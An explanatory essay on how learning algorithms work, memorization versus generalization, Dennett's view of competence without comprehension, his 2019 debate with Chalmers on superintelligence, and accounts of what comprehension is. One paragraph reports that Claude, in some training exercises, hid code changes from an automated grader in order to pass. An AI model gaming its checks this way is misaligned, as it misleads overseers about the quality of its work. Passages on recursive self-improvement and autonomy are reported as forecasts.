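# Will better learning algorithms produce comprehension or superintelligence?

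## How learning algorithms work and what is being asked of them

A learning algorithm improves a system's performance on a task by adjusting the system to data or feedback, so programmers don't have to write each rule by hand. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is made this way, and the resulting systems outdo people at a growing number of intellectual tasks. One question is whether such systems come to comprehend what they do, that is, grasp what they are dealing with and why it is so. The other is whether they will become superintelligent, or roughly, far better than humans in virtually every domain that matters to us.

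Superintelligence concerns the results a machine achieves, while comprehension concerns how it achieves them. People often confuse the two because both concern the same machines. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. A child who sees why 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3 understands something about multiplication without outperforming anyone.

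That leaves four possible pairs of answers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, leans towards yes on both. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports his view that language models understand language. Fortune (2026) reports his forecast that AI will surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and may equal Einstein within about twenty years. A researcher who credits today's models with some real grasp of their subject matter, but expects progress to level off within the human range, would answer yes on comprehension and no on superintelligence. A philosopher of mind who ties understanding to consciousness or a living body, but sees no limit to what a machine without either could do, would give the opposite answers. A critic who considers superintelligence a fantasy and language models "stochastic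 parrots", a label that Freeborn (2026) attributes to sceptics in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, would answer no to both.

### Gradient descent

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, which are long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds other adjustable numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The results go to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. To improve it, the designers need an objective function, which measures how well the system is doing, and training adjusts the network to raise that measure. Often they measure error instead, called the loss, and training lowers it.

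Suppose a system has a single weight, *w*, and computes its output by multiplying its input by *w*. The training data consist of one example: for the input 2, the right output is 6. With the squared error as the loss,

$$\text{loss} = (2w - 6)^2,$$

the slope of the loss, meaning the rate at which it changes as *w* increases, is 8*w* − 24. Gradient descent moves *w* a small way against the slope, again and again. Let each move be 0.05 times the slope.

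If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so the first update raises *w* by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6, the loss 5.76 and the slope −9.6, so the second update raises *w* by 0.48 to 2.28. That brings the output to 4.56 and the loss to about 2.07. Further updates bring *w* closer and closer to 3, a number that appears nowhere in the program. The updates have to be small because with a multiplier above 0.25 instead of 0.05, each one would jump past 3 and land farther from it than the one before.

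A large network has billions of weights, each with its own slope. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one sweep, working backwards from the error at the output. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as assigning each weight its share of the blame for a wrong guess. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, Freeborn trained a network with about 700 adjustable numbers on some 260,000 points from a hilly landscape. The trained network approximates the hills with a surface of many flat facets joined at their edges. In this literal sense, gradient descent fits curves to data, though the result may also be described in other ways.

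### Reinforcement learning

The procedure above needs a right answer for every example, and often none is available. In chess, for instance, nobody can list the best move for every position, but it is easy to see who won. Reinforcement learning uses a score for the result instead. The system has a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. It acts, the situation changes, it acts again, and at some point it receives a numerical reward. The update then raises the probability of the actions that led to high reward and lowers that of the others. When the policy is a neural network, this update usually uses gradient descent, so the two methods overlap.

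The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of reinforcement learning commonly used for mathematics. The model produces several answers to the same problem, a checking program scores each answer +1 or −1, and the update depends on how each score compares with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is −0.5, so the correct answers are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The update then changes the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore requires the model to succeed at least occasionally.

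### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search looks for solutions without using slopes. It starts with a population of candidates, then repeatedly scores them all, discards the worse ones, copies the better ones, and makes small random changes to the copies. Some versions also combine parts of two candidates.

In the one-weight problem, we can start again from *w* = 1 and make copies with random changes, say 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6. We keep 1.6, which has the lowest loss, 7.84, and discard the others. Its own altered copies might be 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2, and we would keep 2.2, which has a loss of 2.56. The search approaches 3 without calculating which direction 3 is in. Most of the trials are wasted, and with billions of weights that takes a lot of computation. But the method also works on things that have no slope, such as computer programs or the shape of an antenna, as long as somebody can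 score them. Some recent systems use a language model to rewrite the candidate programs, which makes the changes far less random.

### Chosen objectives and unplanned means

In all three methods, people choose the objective, the data, the form of the network and the size of the steps. The process then finds the solution, which the designers often cannot explain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning began on their own to write out intermediate steps, backtrack from failed lines of reasoning and check their work. These habits improved the result, and the reward depended on the result.

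A model can also meet its objective in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated grader to pass. The developers wanted honest work, but the objective they had managed to specify was a passing grade.

Biological evolution runs the same loop of variation, selection and copying, except that nobody chose its measure of success. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) use the comparison to argue that a simple objective can produce complex machinery, just as the goals of staying alive and reproducing gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds.

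### Training a language model in 2026

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text. It receives the text as tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network uses a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, mixes in information from the tokens before it. The list for "bat" may at first contain traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The network finally outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

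Van Duijn and colleagues write the objective, which training pushes up, as

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1};\, \Theta),$$

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for all the weights. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the term for that token is −0.69; if it gave it 0.01, the term is −4.6. No human being has to label anything, because the text contains its own answers. This is why developers can use so much of it.

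*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of the whole sequence. The largest model has about 375 billion weights. Its pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing, covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, including a large amount of text generated by other models. The team then trained it with the same objective on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, with more long documents, more worked reasoning and records of models carrying out tasks. During this stage they also lengthened the passage the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

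A pre-trained model can continue any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using methods that vary between developers. One method is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. In another, people judge the model's responses, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Many developers now have another AI model do much of the judging. Anthropic says its own post-training aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

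The third ingredient is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing a proof that a proof assistant accepts or code that passes its tests. It is behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The K2 Team trained five specialised copies of their largest model this way, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, the use of tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions it cannot answer. Each copy worked in a practice environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the weights of the five copies into one model and trained it on a final round of demonstrations. It is unsettled how much of a model's ability comes from each stage. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether post-training adds knowledge or mainly gives access to knowledge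 from pre-training.

After training, the weights do not change in ordinary use. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Examples in a user's request can still alter what the model does without changing the weights, sometimes enough for it to perform a new task. Researchers call this in-context learning.

To work as an agent, the model also needs an ordinary computer program called the harness. Suppose the task is to fix a software bug. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools. The model's output includes a command, perhaps to run the tests. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there with another command. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing continues until the task is finished or the harness stops it, and may run for hours without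 human involvement. Records of such sessions can be used to train later models.

### Generalization and memorization

With its weight at 3, the one-weight system returns 15 for the input 5, which was not in its training data. A table with the single entry "for 2, answer 6" does just as well on the training example but has no answer for 5. The system generalizes, meaning that it succeeds on cases that were not in its training data, while the table only memorizes, or stores, the training case. To tell generalization from memorization, developers hold back some of their data as a test set and measure the system's error on it.

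Generalization always depends on something besides the data. A single example, with input 2 and output 6, fits the rules "multiply by 3", "add 4" and "square it and add 2" equally well, but for the input 5 the last two rules give 9 and 27. The system arrived at 15 only because its design allowed no other kind of rule. Large networks allow a huge variety of rules, so according to older statistical theory they should have done badly. A network with more weights than training examples can store every example, including the noise, which should ruin its predictions for new cases.

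Experiments contradicted this. Freeborn describes a 2017 study in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could only have done by memorizing them, yet networks of the same design generalized well when the labels were genuine. Later researchers found that as a network grows, its error on new cases often falls, rises around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. The capacity to memorize therefore doesn't stop a network from generalizing, but it does mean that a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the network generalizes.

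Language models both memorize and generalize. They can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is the narrowest of the definitions of memorization that *Learned or Memorized* (2026) lists, and they can also write sentences that nobody has written before. Some memorization is necessary, because facts such as the capital of Australia can't be derived from general principles. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites recent mathematical work in which one network stores individual facts and generalizes rules at the same time, and it treats memory as the foundation of generalization.

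To an outside observer, a correct answer looks the same whether a model recalled it or worked it out. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) builds on the fact that a chess player can handle a well-known opening position from recall but needs more than recall for an unfamiliar one. It is often hard to tell which positions are unfamiliar to a language model, because models are trained on much of the internet and commercial developers seldom publish their training data. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident, a problem called contamination, so some test-makers keep some of their questions private.

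Freeborn suggests that disputes over whether a model generalizes or merely memorizes are often disputes about whether it understands. Asking about generalization is useful because researchers can measure error on new cases but have no comparable measure of comprehension. People can still disagree, however, about how new a case must be. A model may do well on fresh examples that resemble its training data and fail when conditions change, and people who agree on all its scores can still disagree about whether it understands the subject.

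## Competence without comprehension

A system can do a task well without understanding it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension, and he thought it was normal in living things, not peculiar to machines. He thought comprehension usually came after competence, if at all, whereas most people assume that comprehension comes first and produces competence. Dennett used the idea to defend the possibility of machines that understand, but he also thought superintelligent machines were very far off. It isn't immediately obvious how these two views fit together.

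### Darwin and Turing

In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett credits the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. The title comes from Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin. MacKenzie complained that Darwin's theory allowed such a machine to be made without knowing how, so that "Absolute Ignorance" took the place of "Absolute Wisdom". Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Natural selection keeps the variants that reproduce well and loses the rest. Over billions of years, this has produced eyes and wings without any understanding of what they are for.

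Turing did something similar for calculation. When he wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated tables for navigation or gunnery and needed some mathematics to do it. Turing broke the clerk's work into smaller and smaller steps until none required judgment. For example, a clerk who has trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999 can cross off one digit from each number in turn until one runs out, which requires only the ability to tell a 9 from a blank. What the clerk does next depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, so a machine with a matching set of states can do the same work. Turing also showed that a single machine of this kind can carry out any computation if given the right instructions.

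Turing and the programmers who came after him understood arithmetic, so one might object that the machine's competence still comes from a mind. Dennett replies that evolution, which understands nothing, produced the programmers. He adds that Turing saw in 1950 how a machine could learn if experience changed some of its rules while the rules governing those changes stayed fixed. Gradient descent fits this description, since the program that updates the weights stays the same during training.

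### A termite colony, a calculator and a schoolchild

Dennett's favourite example of competence without comprehension was the Australian cathedral termite. Its elaborate structures regulate the colony's temperature and gases, but the termites don't know that (Tufts Now, 2017). He liked to compare a termite castle to the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, because the two look alike. There are reasons for the shape of both, but only Gaudí "had reasons for the shapes he ordered", as Dennett wrote in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017, quoted in Prospect). Dennett called the reasons for the mound's shape free-floating rationales. An engineer could discover them, but until somebody does, nobody knows them.

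The termites are a good example of competence without comprehension, though partly because of a rule that Dennett applied to such cases. As Clatterbuck (2018) describes it in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, the rule is that we shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension when competence is enough to explain its behaviour. This is a sensible default, but it only sets the burden of proof and can't show that comprehension is absent. Dennett also applied this thinking to people. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that we don't understand most of what we do to stay alive and cope with one another. His example was disgust, which steers people away from certain things for good reasons that scientists have only recently worked out.

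The engineers who designed the pocket calculator understood its design, but no part of the device knows what a number is. Within its range it is nearly always right, even about pairs of numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so generalization alone doesn't amount to comprehension in the ordinary sense. It can do nothing outside that range, such as work out that a question about floor tiles calls for multiplication, or notice that its user has pressed the wrong key.

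A schoolchild is the hardest of the three cases. A child who has memorized the times tables up to 12 can answer 7 × 8 but is stuck at 7 × 13. A second child, who has practised long multiplication, can work out 347 × 26 without knowing why the second row moves one place to the left. A third knows that 26 is 20 + 6, can explain the shift, and can reconstruct the method after forgetting a step. All three children would get the same mark on a test of the times tables. Dennett grants that "comprehend in order to be competent" is nearly always good advice for human beings, which may be why people find it so hard to believe that anything else could be competent without comprehension.

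Even in children, however, competence often comes before comprehension. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, points out that children use words long before they understand what words are or fully grasp what they mean. Practice then gradually leads to understanding. Drill in long multiplication may do the same, so rote learning can be an early stage of comprehension as well as a substitute for it.

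### Comprehension by degrees

The idea that comprehension arrives gradually is central to Dennett's view. In the 2012 essay he describes a computer as a stack of levels, each of which "sorta" understands something. The central processor sorta understands addition, because it reliably adds when instructed to. Some levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for errors. Higher still, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger, and Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, sorta understands the questions. Each level does its job well enough for the next level to build on it. Dennett argues that if engineers keep adding levels, they eventually reach competences that deserve to be called comprehension, and that there is no exact level at which this happens. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands her sentence,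 and Dennett says that he himself sorta understands *E* = *mc*².

The parts of a mind therefore needn't understand anything for the mind to understand, just as a tomato can be red although its atoms have no colour. Dennett (2018) concludes in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a summary of his 2017 book: "A cascade of uncomprehending competences can thus deliver comprehension, given the right organization."

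The book also describes intermediate steps, which David Lindeman's review *Daniel C. Dennett. From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018) sets out. Evolution fixes the behaviour of "Darwinian" creatures. "Skinnerian" creatures learn from the results of what they do. "Popperian" creatures test an action internally before they risk it in the world. "Gregorian" creatures, namely humans, also use thinking tools from their culture, such as words, maps and arithmetic. Dennett thought that these tools, more than any difference in the brain, explain why humans understand so much more than other apes.

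Some philosophers reject this approach because they think a thing either understands something or it doesn't. To them, a calculator "sorta understands" addition only as a figure of speech, just as a thermometer "sorta feels" the heat. Dennett's comparison with evolution doesn't quite answer them. Biologists can call an animal a "sorta mammal" because they can list which mammalian traits it had and which it lacked. To treat comprehension the same way, Dennett has to specify what increases at each step. He tries to do this with his four kinds of creature, and his case for gradualism depends on how convincing that attempt is.

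### Tools, not colleagues

Dennett still did not expect superintelligence soon. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, wrote that it looked like an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to carry a frightening punch line. In the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he granted that it is possible in principle. But Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes him as calling the task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than its cheerleaders had claimed.

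Dennett made the case at greater length in a March 2019 debate with David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is the transcript. Dennett began with things that are possible but that nobody will ever do, such as building a bridge across the Atlantic, which would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He thought the same of conscious AI, because we already have plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would be worse.

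He also thought it would be extraordinarily hard. Watson had taken a huge amount of skilled work, and he estimated that the system amounted to less than one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI. Turning it into an autonomous agent would take many "person-centuries", and nobody knew how to do it.

Deep learning didn't change his mind, because he thought its products, which he called "pattern-finding fabrics", were the wrong sort of thing. They are superb at finding rare items in large amounts of data, but nobody had made them into anything like an agent with goals of its own. He saw two ways to try. Engineers could design the agent from the top down and install the goals themselves, which he expected to be brittle and much harder than people think. Or they could let the systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, but then they would no longer decide how much autonomy the systems had.

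Dennett said that we want smart tools, not artificial colleagues. A colleague can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision. But people can back up a machine and restore it, and he thought this invulnerability set it apart from us. It is hard to see what would make such a machine keep a promise. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) proposed that we build something like oracles, with no fear of death and no loves or hates to distract them.

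### Ceding authority

Dennett worried more about machines that are much less capable than people think. In the 2015 piece he says the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He expected this to happen gradually, because each step makes sense at the time. Doing large sums on paper is silly when a calculator is faster. Satellite navigation tracks our location better than we do. If a program diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. After enough such steps, people may become unable to manage without the machines, or to tell when the machines are wrong.

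Dennett thought people were very easily fooled about what a machine understands. In the 1990s he worked on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose eyes followed visitors around the room. He told the Brooklyn audience that one of his teaching assistants shook its hand and screamed "It's alive!", though the arm was only clamped to a bench. He blamed designers who give their products human voices and canned jokes. Maden reports that Dennett's book calls for laws that would make advertisers admit their software's shortcomings and would jail anyone who creates an AI that impersonates a human being. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* records that by 2023, after chatbots had become popular, he was calling such "counterfeit people" the most dangerous artifacts in human history.

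The philosopher Alva Noë, in a reply carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), agreed that the fear of dependence was realistic. If the electricity failed for good, we would return to nineteenth-century conditions without the skills people had then. But he said that human beings have always relied on technology. Dennett's evidence that today's dependence is different is mostly anecdotal: people forget how to read maps, and hardly anybody can calculate a square root by hand.

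Dennett's worry is also slightly at odds with his theory that competence doesn't require comprehension. He himself says that doctors ought to use the diagnostic program if it proves more reliable. But a machine's lack of comprehension probably still matters in unusual cases. We trust an experienced doctor with a strange combination of symptoms because we assume that she knows why the usual treatment works. People who assume the same about the program will give it cases on which nobody has tested it.

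### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers agreed with much of this, and Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening statement except the emphasis. Chalmers began with the range of possible minds. He thought that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived, along with perhaps 10²⁰ animals whose minds are of some interest, occupied only a tiny part of it. Computers can explore the rest. Learning and artificial evolution can both develop simple minds in ways their designers didn't plan. The most powerful method would be AI that designs better AI, which then designs something better still, until the result is as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse.

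The two men differed most over whether people would be content with tools. Dennett's model was Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to us. Chalmers pointed out that Tesla had already added a button that makes the car follow the route, at least on freeways. He expected the same in finance, science and above all war, where a human who has to approve each step will be too slow. He didn't think ethical principles would stop it. He had helped draw up 23 of them at a conference in Asilomar, including one against an AI arms race. But when he asked an audience at the US military academy at West Point whether superintelligence should be prevented, they said no, and preferred an American one to a Chinese one.

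Dennett and Chalmers also meant different things by autonomy. Dennett equated it with free will and saw no reason to give it to a machine. Chalmers called a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. He wasn't sure that this required consciousness, and he thought human safety depends on what the systems can do. Dennett said that if the incentives did lead to truly autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", but he didn't show that they were weaker than Chalmers supposed.

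### The forecasts in December 2026

In 2019, Chalmers thought it unlikely that AI would reach general human intelligence by 2039, and he didn't expect superintelligence within fifty years. No system is superintelligent yet, but AI has advanced much further in under eight years than his remarks would lead one to expect, and his forecast for 2039 now looks doubtful.

He was right about autonomy. People now let language models work as agents because it is useful. All the methods he listed are also in use to some extent, and developers already use models to help train other models. But people still direct the design of new systems, so the runaway process he described remains a forecast.

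Dennett was wrong about how far away agents were. The tailoring he thought would be difficult was fairly light, consisting of some further training on tasks and a harness to carry out the model's commands. His estimate of the labour may have been about right, but a company with 2,000 technical staff puts in twenty person-centuries a year, so a well-funded industry can complete "many person-centuries" of work quickly. One can still defend him by saying that these agents pursue goals that users give them and have none of their own. That defence preserves his definition of an agent, but not his argument that the lack of agents was a reason not to worry yet.

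Dennett predicted how people would react to AI better than he predicted how AI would develop. In Brooklyn he said that it would be easy to convince people that robots are conscious, and hard to convince them otherwise. Three years later, as Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* recounts, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Chalmers had cited research in which the presence of eyes did most to persuade people that a system is conscious, but LaMDA persuaded Lemoine without eyes. Dennett also expected care of the elderly to be the major market for AI, but so far developers have put much more effort into programming and office work. His prediction that we would never see conscious AI can't be tested, because there is no accepted test for consciousness.

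### Difficulty, cost and architecture

In Dennett's theory, comprehension consists of parts that comprehend nothing, and a blind process put them together. If so, nothing in principle prevents a learning algorithm from doing the same. Dennett accepted this and attacked philosophers who didn't. Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism* reprints a 1995 passage in which he criticizes John Searle for holding that no process of building better and better algorithms could ever give a machine the original "aboutness" of human thought. Dennett thought Searle's view turned the mind into a miracle. His doubts about AI must therefore be about difficulty, cost or architecture.

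Dennett's argument from difficulty is weaker than it looks. In 2019 he took the fact that nobody knew how to build autonomous AI as a sign that it was far off. But he also drew from Darwin the lesson that one can make a beautiful machine without knowing how, and training a network works in much the same way. He stressed, too, that the brain is fantastically complicated, with 86 billion neurons and perhaps important work going on in other cells. That matters a great deal for copying a brain, but in the same debate he remarked that the researchers who set out to imitate human thought had done badly, while those who used whatever worked had ended up with deep learning. The remaining difficulty is that a blind search may take a very long time. Evolution needed more than three billion years, although engineers can search much faster.

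The argument from cost depends on comparing AI to a bridge across the Atlantic. Half a bridge is worthless, so nobody will pay for the first mile, whereas a slightly better AI system is already worth something to its users, and its sales help pay for the next one. Dennett recognized this when he wrote about dependence on AI, calling each step "an offer you can't refuse". If people can't refuse to hand over a little more authority each time, it is hard to see why they would refuse to build a slightly more autonomous machine.

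Dennett's remaining argument, about architecture, is his best. Uncomprehending parts yield comprehension only "given the right organization", and a pattern-finding system may not have it. When asked in Brooklyn what was missing, he named the ability to examine one's own internal states, then to examine that examination, and so on without limit. He thought humans were the only animals that could do this. In the *Wired* essay, he also called current AI parasitic on human intelligence because it couldn't get beyond its data by reflecting on its own thinking and goals.

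Dennett's charge of parasitism doesn't separate machines from people as clearly as his argument requires. He holds that people understand so much because they take over words, maps and calculus from others, and a language model's training text is full of the same tools. The essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* goes much further than he would have, claiming that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". A defender of Dennett can answer that children learn to use the tools to examine and correct their own thoughts, whereas a network might only reproduce what other people's thinking has left in the text.

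*Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, notes that Dennett had once treated agency as a matter of degree and of the stance we take towards a thing, but now insisted that AI had no true agency. The two views can be reconciled if his line between tools and colleagues is a rule about responsibility. Such a rule can set a sharp boundary even where the underlying ability varies by degree, just as most countries let people vote at eighteen although judgment develops gradually. The distinction would then be advice about whom to hold responsible, and it would remain good advice for some time even if AI systems had begun to understand.

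## What counts as comprehension

Dennett thought comprehension grows by degrees, but people disagree about what it consists of, and their accounts are of four main kinds. On an ability-based account, understanding a subject means performing well across a wide range of it, including on questions about what would happen if things were different. On a model-based account, the system must also have and use an adequate internal model of the subject. On an explanatory account, understanding requires a grasp of why things are so, or of principles that unify many facts. On an experience-based account, only a conscious being can understand anything.

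*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the dispute as it stood when ChatGPT appeared. One side pointed to the models' scores on tests of language and reasoning. The other replied that the models had learned how words go together but had no experience of the world and no mental model of it. The paper also cites a survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% said yes and 49% said no. The question didn't specify the sense, so two researchers could have given opposite answers while expecting the same behaviour from the models.

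### Performance over a wide range

The computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, offer an ability-based definition that is exact enough to test. They point out that nobody simply understands; people understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore define a subject as a set of questions, together with a probability for each question and a rule that gives every answer a mark from 0 to 1. A mark of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the subject if

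$$\text{average mark} \ge G \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{ridiculous answer}) \le R,$$

where *G* is a passing grade such as 0.7 and *R* is tiny, say 0.0005. An ordinary mistake only costs marks, but a system that is usually brilliant and now and then absurd fails outright. "I don't know" earns a low mark as an answer to 1 + 1 and a high one as an answer to an unsolved problem.

Nobody can ask every question, so the tester draws some at random. About 1,000 are usually enough to estimate the average mark, but ruling out rare ridiculous answers takes many more. A system that gives a ridiculous answer 0.3% of the time still has a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without one, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. By the same calculation, it takes about 6,000 answers without a ridiculous one to rule out a rate above 0.05%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb, which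 would cost $100,000 if a human marker charges $10 an answer. In 2024 they judged that language models passed on very narrow subjects, such as capital cities, and failed on anything larger.

The choice of questions matters as much as the number. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

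"What if" questions can expose the same weakness. In one standard puzzle, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the solver has to say what she believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a variant with a transparent bag, which lets her see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved the usual puzzle but often missed the difference the transparent bag made. Some of these errors may have come from gaps in knowledge about transparent bags, because models did better when researchers stated that the person could see inside.

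### A model that the system uses

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think that a system comprehends if it performs well enough. They follow the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. Defenders of model-based accounts also want to know how a system gets its answers.

Freeborn defines what he calls systematic understanding as a relation between a system and some property of a target. Take a program that predicts the position of Mars. It understands the position of Mars insofar as it meets four conditions:

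- Part of the program serves as an adequate model of the planet's motion.
- This model tracks the planet's position without memorizing it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the planet, so that a certain number in the program stands for a certain place in the sky.
- The program can use the model to derive the position, at least approximately.

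"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model may simplify or even distort. In a neural network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a photograph or sentence into numbers and the resulting numbers into an answer. Freeborn therefore attributes understanding to the whole working system rather than to the weights alone. The last condition excludes cases in which someone else has to extract the information. If a scientist can extract the position of Mars from a network with a separate tool, the network contains that information but may be unable to use it.

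Freeborn explains memorization in terms of compression. Let *L* be the length of the shortest description of something. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

that is, if it takes less space to write down the hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, than to list the data. For example, a table of all products of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, whereas the method of long multiplication fits on a page and yields every one of them. A system that only memorizes achieves no compression, and so on Freeborn's account it has no systematic understanding at all.

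Freeborn also requires a system's predictions to stay about the same when irrelevant things change, because compression alone isn't enough. An image classifier can compress its training data by relying on the photographs' backgrounds, which happen to correlate with the right labels. The more a system compresses the real regularities, and the more irrelevant changes its predictions withstand, the better it understands.

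He illustrates the degrees of comprehension with four astronomers, each of whom understood more than the one before, although they were all predicting the same planets. Tycho Brahe's records let him predict Mars's position in the short term. Johannes Kepler derived its positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Carl Friedrich Gauss derived that weakening from a field that spreads out evenly in three dimensions.

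The definition is deliberately undemanding. A pocket calculator seems to satisfy it for multiplication, because it derives products by a general method and its keys and display supply the bridge principles. Anyone who denies that a calculator understands multiplication must therefore require more than Freeborn does. He accepts this because he wants a basic notion that both sides of the dispute can apply to machines, and add to if they wish, rather than an analysis of the everyday word.

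### Grasping why

A child hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. She now knows why the house burned down, but she may have no idea how wiring can start a fire. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't yet understand why it burned down. The philosopher Yu Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this case to separate knowledge from understanding, and builds on earlier work that puts the difference into logical notation. Let φ be the fact that the house burned down. To understand why φ, a person must know something of the form

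$$t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi),$$

where *t*₁ explains φ, and *t*₂ explains why *t*₁ explains it. Here *t*₁ is the faulty wiring, and *t*₂ might be that a damaged wire can overheat and set light to the material around it. The child has *t*₁ but lacks *t*₂. Wei treats this minimal grasp as level 1 and ordinary understanding as level 2. Scientific understanding comes higher up, and ideal understanding would meet the standard at every finite level.

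The obvious evidence for this kind of understanding is a good explanation, followed by good answers to follow-up questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham value explanations too, because one explanation can stand in for many answers. If a system states the procedure it uses to multiply, the tester can check that instead of thousands of products. But this works only if the system actually used that procedure and would use it every time. Whether it did depends on its inner workings, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham otherwise treat as irrelevant.

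### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) combine the model-based and explanatory approaches. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect, and then distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models based on what the model connects.

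Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of a single thing. One text may call the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, another may describe it as the orange bridge in San Francisco, and a third may mention it in Japanese. A model has something like a concept of the bridge if one internal pattern stands for it in all these cases. Researchers have found such a pattern, and Beckmann and Queloz explain how to show that it represents the bridge. The pattern must respond to the bridge under many descriptions, and nothing else should activate it as strongly. It must also affect what the model says, so the model should start talking about the bridge if researchers artificially strengthen the pattern. Without this check, researchers couldn't rule out that the pattern accompanies mentions of the bridge but the model doesn't use it.

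A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects its concepts in line with the facts. A model that links its concept of Marie Curie to its concept of a physicist does more than tend to output the words together. Curie's profession is fixed, but other facts change, and the model then has to update its internal representation, for instance by tracking the pieces on a game board as it reads a list of moves.

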